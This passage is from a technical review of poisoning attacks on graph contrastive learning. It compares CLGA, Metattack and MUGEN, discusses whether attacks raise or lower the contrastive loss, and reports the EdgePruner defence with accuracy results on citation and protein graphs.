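Zhang and colleagues don't list clean accuracy beside these scores, so the loss can only be estimated. On Cora, the highest accuracy under any attack they tried was 77.1%. If clean accuracy is at least that high, CLGA lowers accuracy by at least 9 points when it changes 10% of the edges. The same method gives an estimated loss of at least 12 points on CiteSeer and about 5 on PolBlogs.

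Metattack damages classification on the citation networks far more than CLGA does, but CLGA does relatively better on link prediction. With 10% of Cora's edges changed, the victim model had an 84.2% chance of ranking a real edge above a false one under CLGA and an 85.0% chance under Metattack.

### Raising the loss or lowering it

CLGA raises the contrastive loss, whereas Contrastive Poisoning, MEM and T2UE lower it. An attack that lowers the loss gives the encoder a shortcut, so training seems to succeed. *MUGEN* (Liu, Zhao and Liu, 2026) uses this property to distinguish unlearnable examples from other untargeted poisoning, which doesn't have to leave the data easy to fit. CLGA makes the two views harder to match. An edge between unrelated papers mixes unrelated attributes into both nodes, and at GCA's usual edge-removal rates of 30% and 40%, such an edge appears in exactly one of the two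 views nearly half the time. A victim with a clean graph for comparison might notice the unusually high training loss.

Raising the loss worked poorly on images, both for He and colleagues and in the CLIP tests. CLGA may do better because it retrains the encoder after every change, while the image attacks maximised the loss of a fixed encoder. The image encoders were also tested on clean images, whereas GCA computes the features of its test nodes from the poisoned graph, so the harmful edges are still present when the classifier runs. Some of CLGA's effect may therefore come from corrupted inputs rather than a badly trained encoder. Running the poisoned encoder on the clean graph would show how much of the effect is due to each.

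Whether an attack raises or lowers the contrastive loss also affects the defence. Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2023) found in *EdgePruner* that CLGA mostly adds edges, and that on Cora all 528 changes were additions. The new edges joined dissimilar papers, with an average attribute similarity of 0.029, compared with 0.167 for the original edges. EdgePruner repeatedly deletes the edge whose removal should lower the contrastive loss most, choosing only among edges between dissimilar nodes. On Coauthor-CS, a network of researchers, it raised GCA's accuracy under attack from 81.3% to 90.9%. Against a poison that lowers the loss, the same rule would probably spare the harmful changes and delete genuine edges.

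MUGEN is a loss-lowering attack for graphs. It perturbs the attributes of training nodes but leaves the edges unchanged. It optimises the noise on a supervised network, with a separability term taken from Transferable Unlearnable Examples. Liu, Zhao and Liu also tested the noise on GRACE, a contrastive method, using protein graphs. For classifying whole graphs, the noise lowered GRACE's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) from 0.720 to 0.623, while random noise of the same variance did no harm. For classifying single nodes, MUGEN lowered the score from 0.626 to 0.504, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.561. These test graphs were clean, so the drop reflects what the encoder learned. MUGEN's noise depends on labels, whereas a closer counterpart to Contrastive Poisoning would minimise GRACE's own loss without them.
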